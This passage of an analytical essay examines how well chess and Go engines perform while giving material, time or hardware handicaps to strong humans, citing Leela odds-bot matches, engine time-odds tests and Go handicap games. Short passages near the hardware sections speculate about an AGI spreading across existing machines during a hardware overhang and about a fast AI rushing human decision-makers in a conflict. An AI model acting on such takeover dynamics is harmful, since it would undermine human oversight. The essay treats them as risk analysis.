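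The odds bots take risks of this kind all the time. In one of the Lichess examples, Leela retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange. An opponent of its own strength would probably punish the retreat, but a human often fails to, and Leela can still use the knight to complicate the game. Leela Chess Zero reports that at queen-for-knight odds, the bot often aimed for closed positions where the human could not see how to win without giving back some material. Players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

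In the example, the trap scores 60% on average against players who miss the retreat and 1% against those who find it, while the defensive move scores 5%. The trap is therefore the better choice unless the opponent finds the retreat more than about 93% of the time, so the engine's model of the opponent can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right move. Against a perfect opponent the trap is worse, but only by four percentage points, because an engine so far behind scores little with the defensive move too.

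The drawback of search-contempt grows once the bot has caught up. Joshi gives an example from a game that Leela played against itself in ordinary chess, with N_scl at only 5. The position was level, and ordinary search would have kept it level with a rook move. Search-contempt instead pushed a pawn, because it assumed an opponent who would not look beyond first impressions. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the network's initial evaluation of the resulting position was 0.004, but its true value was about −0.82.

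Something similar happens in the bots' games against people. One regular opponent noticed that the queen-odds bot occasionally made a one-move blunder, sometimes straight out of the opening. Kaufman thought this was probably because the bot's model of its opponent was limited to 40 nodes, which he described as the estimated level of a fair opponent at queen odds. He wrote that the bot has to assume a rather low level of play to win from that far behind.

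The developers have since tried to make these blunders rarer. In August 2025 Joshi, posting on the code-sharing site GitHub as amjshl (2025), added a setting that changes how strongly the simulated opponent favours its most-visited replies. Lucario6607 worked on a version that divides the nodes between the two methods. In one part of the search, the opponent looks for the best reply, which catches most of the blunders. The other part keeps sampling from the frozen counts, and its share grows as the search goes on. According to Lucario6607, this search too "eventually refutes itself" and stops choosing moves that set traps. One proposed fix, drawn from an attack on the Go program KataGo, would run a separate search for the simulated opponent at each of its turns, without access to what the engine had already found.

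Humans can also exploit the bots' habits. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves while it was still far behind, when a draw was better than the likely loss. Kaufman quotes a regular opponent of the queen-odds bot who recommends trading a bishop for a knight in the opening, even when it makes the position worse, and letting the bot take a rook in exchange for a bishop. These trades would often be mistakes in normal chess, but a player with an extra queen can lose a little material to get pieces off the board and still be far ahead.

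## Results against masters and grandmasters

Grandmasters have accepted odds from engines in organised matches since 2007, starting with odds of a single pawn. The table lists the main results, with the engine's points first. Rybka and Komodo were ordinary engines, each among the strongest of its day, and "Leela" means the Leela odds bots.

| Date | Engine | Handicap | Opponent | Time control | Score |
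|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Rybka | A different pawn each game | Jaan Ehlvest | 45'+10" | 5.5–2.5 |
| 2007 | Rybka | A different pawn each game | Joel Benjamin | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| 2007–08 | Rybka | A pawn, engine always Black | Roman Dzindzichashvili | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
| July 2008 | Rybka | Pawn and move | Roman Dzindzichashvili | 30'+20" | 2.5–1.5 |
| September 2008 | Rybka | Mixed | Vadim Milov | 90'+30" | 3.5–4.5 |
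| 2020 | Komodo | Knight | David Smerdon | Rapid | 1–5 |
| Before November 2024 | Komodo Dragon | Knight | Grandmasters, in three matches | Rapid | 7–14 |
| March 2024 | Leela | Knight | David Navara | 5'+3" to 3'+1" | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Leela | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15'+10" | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela | Knight | Awonder Liang | 10'+5" at first, mostly 3'+2" | 9.5–4.5 |
| May 2025 | Leela | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3'+2" | 14–2 |
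| June 2025 | Leela | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3'+2" | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Leela | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90'+30" | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Leela | Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3'+1" | 14–20 |

### From a pawn to a knight

Kaufman (2008), in *The Dzindzi*, recalls joining the Rybka team at the start of 2007, aiming to have the engine give "pawn and move" to a grandmaster in a serious match. At this traditional handicap, the engine plays Black without its f-pawn, which exposes its king and makes its pieces hard to develop. Kaufman thought the handicap large but playable, because a strong player could not win just by trading pieces, as he could with an extra knight. Rybka first played at easier handicaps, giving up other pawns. In July 2008 it played at pawn and move against Dzindzichashvili, a former top-ten player then rated 2548, and won the match with one win and three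 draws.

Dzindzichashvili came close to winning the third game. He built an advantage of about two pawns, missed a sure win, and offered a draw when he was short of time and could not see how to make progress. Kaufman let Rybka play out the final position at three seconds a move, and White won.

Milov, rated 2705 and 28th in the world, was a harder opponent and had more time. Kaufman reported in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (2008) that Milov lost one and drew one of the two games where his only advantage was having White. At pawn and move, he won one and drew one. In four games at "exchange odds", with Rybka missing a rook and Milov a knight, he won one and drew three. In his win at pawn and move, the position became blocked early, and Milov slowly built an attack while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late. Kaufman noted that Rybka often closed the position when behind,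 which made a draw more likely, and he wanted to fix this before it played humans again.

In January 2016 Komodo beat Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 to 1.5 over four games, again giving handicaps smaller than a knight.

An ordinary engine could not make up for a missing knight. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that when he faced Komodo, he had not played a serious game since 2017. He blundered the extra piece back in the opening of the first game and lost badly. He then tried to simplify even at a loss of material, giving up one pawn in the second game to trade queens and another to trade a pair of rooks. On the second day he played the Stonewall Dutch, an opening in which Black locks the centre with pawns, in all three games. This left few tactics for the engine to find, and the blocked positions suited his extra knight. He won all three, though the games were slow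 and one lasted 103 moves.

Smerdon put the rating gap at 900 points, which gives the engine an expected score above 99% under the Elo formula. Komodo scored one point out of six, the result expected of a player rated 280 points below Smerdon. On those figures, the missing knight lowered Komodo's performance by nearly 1,200 rating points, a little more than Kaufman's 2008 estimate of 1,000, though six games give only a rough idea. In a survey before the match, three-quarters of respondents expected the engine to win easily, and very few predicted a close result. Smerdon guesses that people found it too hard to weigh two overwhelming advantages against each other, so they considered one and forgot the other.

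Komodo Dragon, a newer version of Komodo, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three later or similar matches at knight odds. Marcogio9 called this the best official result by any engine against grandmasters at that handicap and speed as of November 2024.

### Leela at knight odds

The first knight-odds bot looked very strong in casual games. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, found that over a month on Lichess it scored 1034.5 points from 1,123 games without its queenside knight, including 57 points from 61 rapid games. It then lost 7–3 to Navara, a grandmaster rated 2688, even though it ran on a machine with four top-end graphics cards for that match.

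Navara was much stronger than the bot's usual opponents, whose Lichess ratings averaged 2389, and he had also prepared. He had played through more than 250 games by hand and given himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. He won the first two games so easily that he shortened the time control from 5'+3" to give the bot more of a chance. He scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3'+2", but only half a point from two games at 3'+1".

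Later in 2024 Leela's developers switched to a network trained on odds games. Lenderman, a grandmaster, played 18 unofficial games against it at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, and Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. This gave Leela five-sixths of the points, the same share Smerdon had taken from Komodo. If the two grandmasters were about equally strong, the best engine's performance at knight odds in rapid chess had risen by about 560 Elo points in four years. The true gain may have been smaller, since Lenderman reportedly began to rush after about ten games.

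Liang's match in December 2024 allows a closer comparison, because his rating was almost identical to Navara's. Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* announced that the match would go to the first side to win six games, starting at 10'+5", and that Liang could ask to change the time control after every two games. Leela won six, drew seven and lost one. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), ten games were played at 3'+2", of which Leela won six and drew four. Liang won one of the other four games and drew three. At 3'+2", Navara had scored 75% against the old bot, while Liang scored 20% against the new one. Because the two players were about equally strong, this suggests that the bot gained about 430 rating points in nine months, though the estimate rests on only 16 games and Navara may have prepared more thoroughly.

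By May 2025 the bot also had its new search method. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura planned to play three games at 3'+2" but played 16. He won the first, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. His score of 12.5% was much better than the 4% that other players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Nakamura had not prepared any openings and was talking as he played. Kaufman thought Nakamura could have done somewhat better, but pointed out that he regularly wins a weekly online tournament for titled players while talking.

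The chess programmer Christopher Whittington replied that the result was hardly surprising in blitz. A year later, Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that such fast games prove nothing because it is far too easy to overlook something simple, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that the bots would do worse with more time on the clock, and suggested that 10'+5" would make an even match between Nakamura and the knight-odds bot. But he answered that titled players are hard to recruit for long games with small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect when people have time to consult a computer. He also thought that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as a typical 2200 player at 30'+10". If he is right, blitz results still measure the bot's strength, but against grandmasters playing several hundred points below their best.

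### Rook odds and the Jerusalem tournament

Kaufman had expected Nakamura to be competitive at rook odds. At the end of June 2025 Nakamura played 14 games at 3'+2", with White in eight, and lost 9.5–4.5. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that Nakamura was surprised to lose because he had thought the larger handicap would make more of a difference. By the Elo formula, the bot performed 338 points above him at knight odds and 130 above at rook odds. Kaufman's usual rule equates this difference of about 200 points with a single pawn. The measured difference may be slightly too small, because the bot had moved to a faster graphics card between the matches.

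Other elite players did no better. Between February and early December 2025, the rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909. Most of these games were played at three minutes plus two seconds per move.

These were casual games. The Jerusalem tournament on 29 November 2025, which Uri Blass organised and partly paid for, was a stricter test. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, 19 players met at a chess club and played two games each, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move, and won prize money for wins and draws. Most played on real boards and entered their moves on Lichess only when they were ready. The organisers could rule out computer help because the players were all in one place. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers in the United States and moved at blitz speed, with one machine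 playing up to 12 games at once.

In the first round, 17 players received a rook, and two lower-rated players received two knights. In the second round, the players who had won at rook odds received only a knight, and one who had lost received two knights. In total, 31 games were played at rook odds, 2 at knight odds and 5 at two-knight odds.

At rook odds Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, just above the level required for the FIDE Master title. With so few games, luck could have moved this figure by about 110 points either way. The organisers ruled one game a draw after a player who was about to force a repetition entered the wrong move.

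The field had two International Masters, three FIDE Masters and four National Masters, a lower title. The bot performed at 2417 against these nine, and its results against everyone else work out at roughly 2210. Kaufman says the odds bots usually perform better against stronger opposition. The bots often allow an early repetition when the opening has gone well for the human, and weaker players accept the draw while stronger ones play on. That doesn't seem to explain the difference in Jerusalem, because the titled players drew more often there, in 5 of their 17 games compared with 3 of 14 for the others. The ratings may also have been out of date. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the untitled juniors were underrated, the bot's performance against them was underrated too. The two groups are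 also so small that the difference could be luck.

The format may have helped the bot a little. First-round winners moved to knight odds, so the bot did not have to give a rook again to the two players who had just beaten it. Both lost at knight odds. One of them was the top-rated player, International Master Yannay Ben Ari (2463).

Kaufman also looked up the players' accuracy on Lichess, a percentage that falls when a move lowers the player's expected score, as judged by Stockfish. Nobody won a rook-odds game with less than 97%, some players drew with as much as 94%, and some lost with 90–92%. Kaufman concluded that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. The winners' high figures partly follow from how Lichess calculates accuracy, because a player who starts with a winning position and keeps it can't have made many costly moves. The losses are more informative, because these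 players made only a modest number of mistakes and still lost, despite having an extra rook and an hour and a half to think.

The results at two-knight odds are much less useful. Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. Three of the five games were against children aged 12 or 13, and one of the draws was due to a computer crash.

### A queen for a knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat the queen-for-knight bot over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Entrants needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500. The handicap gives the human a six-point material lead by the textbook piece values. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave each player three minutes with no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move.

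International Masters and grandmasters played most of the more than 400 games that followed at 3'+1". Only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, winning 20–14 after a losing first day. He said that his many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. The International Master Felix Xie had the second-best score, 25–32, and two others scored around 30% or slightly more. Two of the grandmasters, Max Warmerdam and Jorden van Foreest, tried only the faster time control, and van Foreest stopped after three games, so the games did not fully test what elite players could do with preparation.

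Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March, with Leela playing without both knights and each side having three minutes. The $300 prize would go to the first player with at least ten wins and a winning score overall. He considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, but still expected the winner to need a strength of about 2700. A few days earlier, International Master Kacper Drozdowski had convincingly beaten the two-knight bot in test games played at three minutes plus one second a move.

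Even an extra queen is sometimes not enough to win in very fast games. Nakamura only drew his bullet match with the queen-odds bot. Ehlvest, who had lost to Rybka in 2007 despite having an extra pawn, had an extra queen against Leela at 63 and still lost three of four three-minute games. He thought he had moved too fast.

### How the games are won

Leela usually avoids even trades, for the same reason that titotal looked for them. Kaufman thinks this is right against any opponent, human or engine. But the bots don't always avoid them. Sadler noticed that Leela often exchanges a piece if this makes the opponent's remaining pieces less active, and that it uses its pawns to shut those pieces in.

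One of his examples is a blitz game at knight odds against a player rated 2354 on Lichess. Leela exchanged a pair of bishops and advanced its pawns on the kingside. Black then offered to give back the extra piece for a pawn, which would have freed his position, but Leela ignored the offer. A few moves later, Leela made a quiet king move that trapped Black's rook deep in Leela's half of the board. Black still had plenty of pieces at the end, but they were stuck behind Leela's pawns.

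Closing the board worked against Rybka and Komodo because the engines had no useful plan of their own, which let Milov and Smerdon prepare slowly behind the pawns. It is not a good plan in itself. When Leela closes the position, it usually has more space, and the human has to find a way to break through. Players in the queen-for-knight games who broke through by returning material often failed to win the endings, even though they were still about a piece ahead.

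Most losses seem to involve several mistakes. In his first loss, Navara kept his extra piece and a winning position for almost 40 moves, but he failed to simplify and used most of his time. Leela then opened the centre with a pawn. Navara was still winning, but he needed a series of exact moves. His king was trapped on the back rank and a knight was undefended, and his position collapsed. Kaufman describes a similar pattern in Jerusalem. Leela slowly reduced the deficit until its opponent made a serious error that made the game close, and then it usually won after the opponent made further small errors. He says the errors were rarely obvious blunders, and that masters can usually spot the tactics involved if they have enough time.

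A player with a larger material advantage can make more mistakes and still win. A forum member who had watched Nakamura's rook-odds match noted that someone with an extra queen can lose a piece and still be well ahead. With an extra rook, the same mistake leaves a nearly level game against an opponent no human can beat on level terms. Kaufman wrote in 2026 that at full queen odds the human usually has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder to lose, while at smaller odds players are often gradually outplayed. Whittington asked to see some of the more impressive wins, but Kaufman said he had not had time to sort through the games. For Jerusalem, though, Kaufman published links to all the rook-odds games, so others can check his description.

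When nothing else works, an objectively terrible move may be the best chance. Discussing the Liang match, Kaufman defended choosing a move that allowed a forced checkmate over one that only lost a rook. The checkmate required a sacrifice that even a grandmaster might miss, whereas giving up the rook was "like resigning".

The humans who won generally did the opposite. In Jerusalem and in the matches with Smerdon and Navara, they simplified into winning endings, sometimes by giving back some of the extra material.

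### The limit at each handicap

Most of the Leela figures come from Kaufman, who has a stake in the bots' success. The games are on Lichess, but he decides which players and periods his summaries include, and his estimates for slow games go well beyond the data. The bots had played just over a million games by 6 December 2025, about 70% of them at queen odds. Nearly all were casual, so the total is weak evidence of how well a motivated grandmaster would do.

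| Handicap | Fast games | Classical games (90'+30") |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Well above the world's top 50 at 3'+2" | About 2600 FIDE (Kaufman's estimate) |
| Rook | About 2900 FIDE at 3'+2" | 2321 in 31 games; Kaufman estimates 2400 |
| Queen for knight | About 2580 FIDE blitz at 3'+1" | – |
| Two knights | Probably a little below queen for knight | 1743 in 5 games; Kaufman estimates 2000 for adults |
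| Queen | About 2770 Lichess blitz at 3'+2", with White | – |

The estimate of 2600 for knight odds is the least certain of the classical figures. Kaufman says that Leela's win against Ben Ari confirms it, but Leela would have had an even chance of winning a drawless game even if the true break-even rating were 2463, Ben Ari's own rating. Benjamin, rated 2473, narrowly won an eight-game classical match at knight odds in January 2025, although this was before the new search method. Kaufman would add about 100 points to his classical estimates for a time control of 45'+30", and the same amount for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes prepared openings useless.

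The bots have improved quickly. In early 2024, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-for-knight bot at about 2250 on the site's rapid scale. Two years later Kaufman suggested 2800 for blitz, though some of that difference comes from the faster games. Progress in classical chess since 2008 looks slower. That year Milov narrowly beat Rybka with handicaps that Kaufman valued at about a pawn and a half, apart from two games in which Milov's only advantage was playing White. If Kaufman's current estimates are right, a 2600-rated grandmaster would now need about twice that handicap for an even match against an engine. He still expects a typical grandmaster to win at rook odds with classical time controls.

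## Thinking time and computing power as handicaps

The bots have done best in fast games, and the same grandmaster can lose heavily to a bot at ten minutes a game but beat it at an hour. Thinking time is also a resource, and its value can be measured with the Elo formula, just like that of a missing piece.

### What an hour was worth to Joel Benjamin

Benjamin's games come closest to a controlled comparison, because he played the knight-odds bot at two very different speeds. Just before the January 2025 match, Kaufman reported that Benjamin had won 1 game, drawn 14 and lost 62 with 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move, a score of 10%. In the match he had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, about seven times as long. He won two games, drew five and lost one, winning the match 4.5 to 3.5.

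By the Elo formula, the bot performed 374 points above Benjamin in the quick games and 44 points below him in the match. The extra time therefore improved his performance by about 420 points, or roughly 150 for each doubling. At 10'+3", he scored 28% when the bot was missing a rook, about 210 points better than when it was missing a knight. So having seven times the thinking time helped him about twice as much as playing against a bot missing a rook instead of a knight.

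With only eight games, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 250 to 600 points. The quick games were also casual preparation, so Benjamin may have tried harder in the match. He might also have learned from the quick games, but Blass checked the record and found that his results in them had got slightly worse. In January Benjamin lost 34 of them, drew 7 and won none. Kaufman attributed the decline to regular updates to the bot's opening book.

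The bot also changed during the match, because the developers raised its node limit after the first day. Benjamin scored 2.5 points from the three games before the change and 2 from the five after it. Based on those last five games alone, the extra time would be worth about 300 rating points. But Kaufman called the bot's draw in the final game a miracle, since it had been losing the endgame.

The day after the match, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played nine games against the same bot, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He drew one and lost eight. Benjamin, a 60-year-old with a far lower rating, had just beaten the bot with about 18 times as much thinking time as Caruana had.

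### Blitz and classical games at rook odds

Kaufman made a similar comparison for rook odds in Leela Chess Zero's account of the Jerusalem tournament. The bot had performed at 2909 against elite grandmasters in blitz and at 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem, a difference of 588 points. Kaufman says people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better at 90'+30" than at 3'+2", and he concludes that time matters more in odds games than in ordinary ones.

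The evidence for the extra 100 points is weak. Different people played the two sets of games, and using the bot's performance of 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem would reduce the difference to 492. The comparison does support the large overall effect. A player has about 25 times as long at 90'+30" as at 3'+2", or a little over four and a half doublings. Each doubling is therefore worth between 105 and 125 points, not far below the estimate from Benjamin's games.

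At queen odds, where games are often very short, a little extra time makes a big difference. Kaufman says that even the best players cannot win more games than they lose with one minute a game, and that they need two minutes, or one minute plus one second a move.

### Why slower games help the side that is ahead

When Benjamin and Kaufman were arranging the match, they had planned on 90 minutes a player, but Benjamin thought he would do no worse with an hour. He said that a player with an extra knight mostly needs to make sure he has overlooked nothing. Many moves keep the win, so he doesn't need to find the best one.

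Rough arithmetic shows why checking is so valuable. Suppose a player must play 40 moves without a serious error. If he has a 5% chance of an error on each move, he succeeds in 13% of games. If extra time cuts that chance to 2%, he succeeds in 45%. In real games a player can sometimes survive a serious error, but the bot depends on its opponent's mistakes, so anything that makes them rarer hurts it. In an ordinary game between two people, both players would make fewer errors with more time, and the improvements would roughly cancel out.

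The effect of thinking time does not depend on human weaknesses such as nerves, because it also appears in games between engines. Kaufman's *Stockfish Handicap Matches* discusses tests in which Stockfish 11 gave a knight to Arasan 22, a weaker engine still rated well above any human. The two broke even at the fastest speed, but Arasan came out modestly ahead at slower speeds, so the extra time helped it more than it helped Stockfish.

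### The bot's own time handicap

Leela gave Benjamin time odds as well as a knight. He had an average of two minutes a move over a 40-move game, while the bot, according to Kaufman, took about one second a move on the first day and one and a half after that. It was also playing up to a dozen other games on the same graphics card.

The time handicap weakened the bot very little, because at that time a longer search made it play worse. Moving fast also gave Benjamin less time to think during the bot's turns. Blass pointed out this advantage but thought it hardly mattered in such a long game.

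Search-contempt, which the bots adopted a month later, largely solved the problem of searching too deeply, so moving a hundred times faster than the opponent would be a real handicap with that method. The match therefore shows little about how well an engine can do when it is short of both material and time.

### Better software on slower computers

A slow computer is much like a short time control, since in both cases the engine examines fewer positions. Tests between engines show how much of this disadvantage better software can overcome.

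Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, responded to two strong players who believed that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. He ran Komodo 8, the top engine on a leading rating list, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine from 2006, on a fast desktop computer. Silver timed Komodo on both machines, and it ran about 50 times slower on the phone. The engines played each of three openings twice, swapping colours, with 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds per move. Komodo won four games and drew two, which corresponds to a rating 280 Elo points above its opponent's.

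Silver stopped at six games because he had to enter every move by hand. He was also writing for ChessBase, which sold Komodo. Some readers objected that a program from 2006 might not make full use of a 2014 processor, in which case Shredder's hardware advantage was smaller than 50 to 1.

Newer tests avoid this problem by running both engines on the same computer and giving them different amounts of time. *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a forum thread from 2026, describes a 100-game match between Stockfish 18 and Houdini 6.03, an older engine without a neural network. Houdini had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. Stockfish had nine seconds plus a tenth of a second a move, and won 65.5–34.5. Kovaci later extended the test in the same thread to 20 modern engines, again giving Houdini about 100 times as much time. After 600 games Houdini had scored 49.9%.

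One of Kovaci's games shows how an engine can lose despite having much more time, since searching deeper helps little if the engine misjudges the positions it reaches. At move 20, Houdini searched for 98 seconds to a depth of 24 and rated its position only slightly worse than its opponent's. The opponent, Hobbes, had moved almost instantly after searching to a depth of 17, and rated its own position almost three pawns better. Hobbes was building an attack on the king, and Houdini's evaluation did not reflect the danger until about ten moves later. Blass and Kovaci disagreed about which move lost the game.

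Stockfish has improved in the same way. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, compares version 17 with version 14, the one that titotal played. In games of about ten seconds a side, version 14 needed six times as much time as version 17 to play equally well. In games of about a minute, the page estimates that it would need 16 times as much. This is an extrapolation, because the tests stopped at eight times as much, with version 17 still 46 points ahead.

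### World-champion strength on a 1994 computer

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) asked how old a computer could be and still play at world-champion level with modern software. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but nobody has yet written good enough software. Its author worries that if AGI arrives during an overhang, it could soon run on a great many existing machines.

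The experiment simulated old computers, rather than using them, by limiting how many nodes Stockfish 8 could search in each game. Stockfish 8 played thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older engines. The experiment then used old benchmarks to work out what kind of computer would search that many nodes under tournament conditions.

At full speed, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts its rating at about 3000 on an ordinary desktop computer from 1997. In that year Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Stockfish 8's rating dropped to 2850, Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a processor sold in 1994. So with modern software, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

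The author estimates that the figures for computing power are off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%. An error of that size would barely affect the conclusion, since the cut from full speed to the 486 was about 1,500-fold. The rating of 2850 is less certain, because it comes from games between engines. The simulation also gave the engine more memory than many old machines had.

Better software helps less on very slow machines, since no program can do much with almost no computing power. Leela, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and some older machines could not run the larger networks at all. An AI that depends on specialised chips might likewise be unable to move to ordinary computers.

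These tests are good evidence that better software can overcome a disadvantage in computing power of 50 or 100 to 1, far more lopsided than any material handicap in chess. But the two kinds of handicap work differently, because an engine on a slow computer still has all its pieces and often finds the same move it would have found with more time, while an engine without its queen has fewer good moves to find. The better software also took a lot of computing power to develop, even if it needs little to run. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that neural networks in general take far more computing power to create than to use.

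### What each doubling adds

Each doubling of time or computing power adds less playing strength than the one before. In an older series of tests on the Chessprogramming wiki, going from 10 seconds a game to 20 gained 144 rating points, and the next two doublings gained 133 and 112. Grant (2024), in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, reports that Torch, an engine he helped to develop for Chess.com, gained 87 points when its time went from one second a move to two, and 78 when it went from two to four.

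The gains do not add up, either. Torch with four seconds beat Torch with one second by 139 points, less than the 165 expected from adding the gains of the two doublings. With 32 times as much time, the lead was about 190. John Kominek, another forum member, explained that this was close to the maximum possible in the test. The engines started from openings that favoured White and played each one twice, swapping colours. The version with more time could win with White, but the other version was good enough to draw when it had White. One win and one draw give a score of 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points however large the advantage in time.

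The Stockfish data show how much the choice of openings matters. Giving version 14 eight times as long to think reduced its deficit against version 17. Eight times as long is three doublings, so the average gain per doubling is a third of the improvement.

| Engine | Starting time | Openings | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older engine (Chessprogramming wiki) | 10 seconds a game | – | 144, then 133, then 112 |
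| Torch (Grant) | 1 second a move | Favouring White | 87, then 78 |
| Stockfish 14 (*Useful data*) | 10 seconds a game | Favouring White | about 61 |
| Stockfish 14 | 60 seconds a game | Favouring White | about 39 |
| Stockfish 14 | 10 seconds a game | Balanced | about 41 |
| Stockfish 14 | 60 seconds a game | Balanced | about 21 |

(The games with a fixed time also added a hundredth of that time after every move.)

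Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 Elo points, but by March 2026 it added almost none for the strongest engines. He suspected that the gain would be larger in a version of chess without draws, or on a bigger board. If he is right, the limit comes partly from chess itself, because a good defender has so many ways to draw that a stronger engine often cannot win.

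People gain much more from extra time than engines do. The estimates from the odds games were between 105 and 150 rating points per doubling of thinking time, even at speeds that are very slow by the standards of engine tests. The comparison is loose, because people rarely play well enough for almost every game to be a draw. Still, it suggests that giving both sides more time would help the humans more than the machine.

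### When nobody has to wait for a turn

Because chess players take turns, the game doesn't show one of the main advantages of thinking fast, which is being able to act more often than a slower opponent. In the two minutes that Benjamin spent on an average move, the bot could have chosen about 80 moves at one and a half seconds each, but the rules allowed it only one.

Kaufman's rule of thumb that a pawn is worth about two and a half moves gives some idea of how much this restriction matters. A knight is worth three pawns, so seven or eight free moves should make up for a missing knight. The true number is probably lower, because a player who could move twice in a row could attack a piece and then capture it before the opponent could respond. In games without turns, such as the video game StarCraft II, the faster side can sometimes do something similar.

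The faster side may also be able to limit how long the other side has to think. Benjamin needed his hour to check for oversights, and the bot could not hurry him. In a real conflict, a faster opponent might force people to decide before they had finished checking. It could also work while it waited. Leela played other people during Benjamin's two minutes, and an AI might work on several parts of a plan at once.

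How much this would help depends on how quickly anyone can act on a decision. A fast thinker cannot make concrete set or a ship cross an ocean any sooner, and may have to wait for the result before it knows what to do next. In such work, people would have time to think between moves, much as they do in chess. They might have no time to think in a cyberattack or a financial market, where an action can take a fraction of a second.

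## Go: handicap stones, and amateurs who beat a superhuman program

Handicaps can be adjusted more finely in Go than in chess, because chess has only a few pieces to take away and removing any of them changes the kind of game that follows. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, where the stones stay unless captured. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, by a margin counted in points.

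Black moves first, so White gets compensation points, called komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, puts fair komi at about 7.5 points. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move, and White gives up all or nearly all of the komi. Morse values a two-stone handicap at 18 to 18.5 points, about 7 from the lost komi and the rest from the extra stone.

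In *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, psygo evaluated larger handicaps with KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, and found that each stone adds about 12 to 15 points, so nine stones are worth more than 100. Players can also make smaller adjustments by changing the komi. When Morse practises against KataGo, he starts an otherwise normal game with 35 extra points.

A small handicap in Go also produces positions similar to those in ordinary games. A forum member in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) compared a two-stone start to an ordinary game in which one player has misplayed a corner. A Go program's training includes many positions like that, whereas Leela's included very few in which a side had all its pawns but was missing a bishop.

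### How many stones the best programs can give

A commenter on titotal's Stockfish experiment pointed out that some Go programs had been trained for handicap games. In the commenter's experience, KataGo on consumer hardware could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. Recorded matches suggest a slightly smaller handicap, at least when the human has plenty of time.

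Programs overtook professionals quickly. In August 2016, according to computer-go.info, the top-ranked professional Chou Chun-Hsun won a two-stone game against the program Zen. Zen presumably received the stones, because another top-ranked professional, Cho Chikun, beat it 2–1 without a handicap that year. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and won in 77 moves.

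Fine Art usually beat professionals even when it gave them two stones. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reports that it had won 30 of 34 such games since an upgrade a week before it beat Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, it performed about 350 points above its opponents despite the handicap. Aja Huang, who helped create DeepMind's program AlphaGo, wrote that a later version called Master had beaten him in slow games after giving him four stones. Huang is a strong amateur, so his losses are weaker evidence of how many stones a top professional would need.

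| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Fine Art | Professionals, including Ke Jie | Two stones | Program won 30 of 34 |
| By January 2018 | Master | Aja Huang | Four stones | Program won |
| November 2018 | Fine Art | Li Qincheng | Two stones, possibly with full komi | Li won |
| December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | One extra move | Lee won the first game |
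| July 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jinseo | Two stones | Shin won 2–1 |

The two earlier human wins were single games, and the handicaps may have differed from the usual ones. Another forum member believed that Li Qincheng's opponent still received the full 7.5 points of komi, which would have cut Li's starting lead from about 18 points to about 11. In *Human vs AI handicap go*, Smith (2019) described Lee Sedol's win over HanDol as unexpected.

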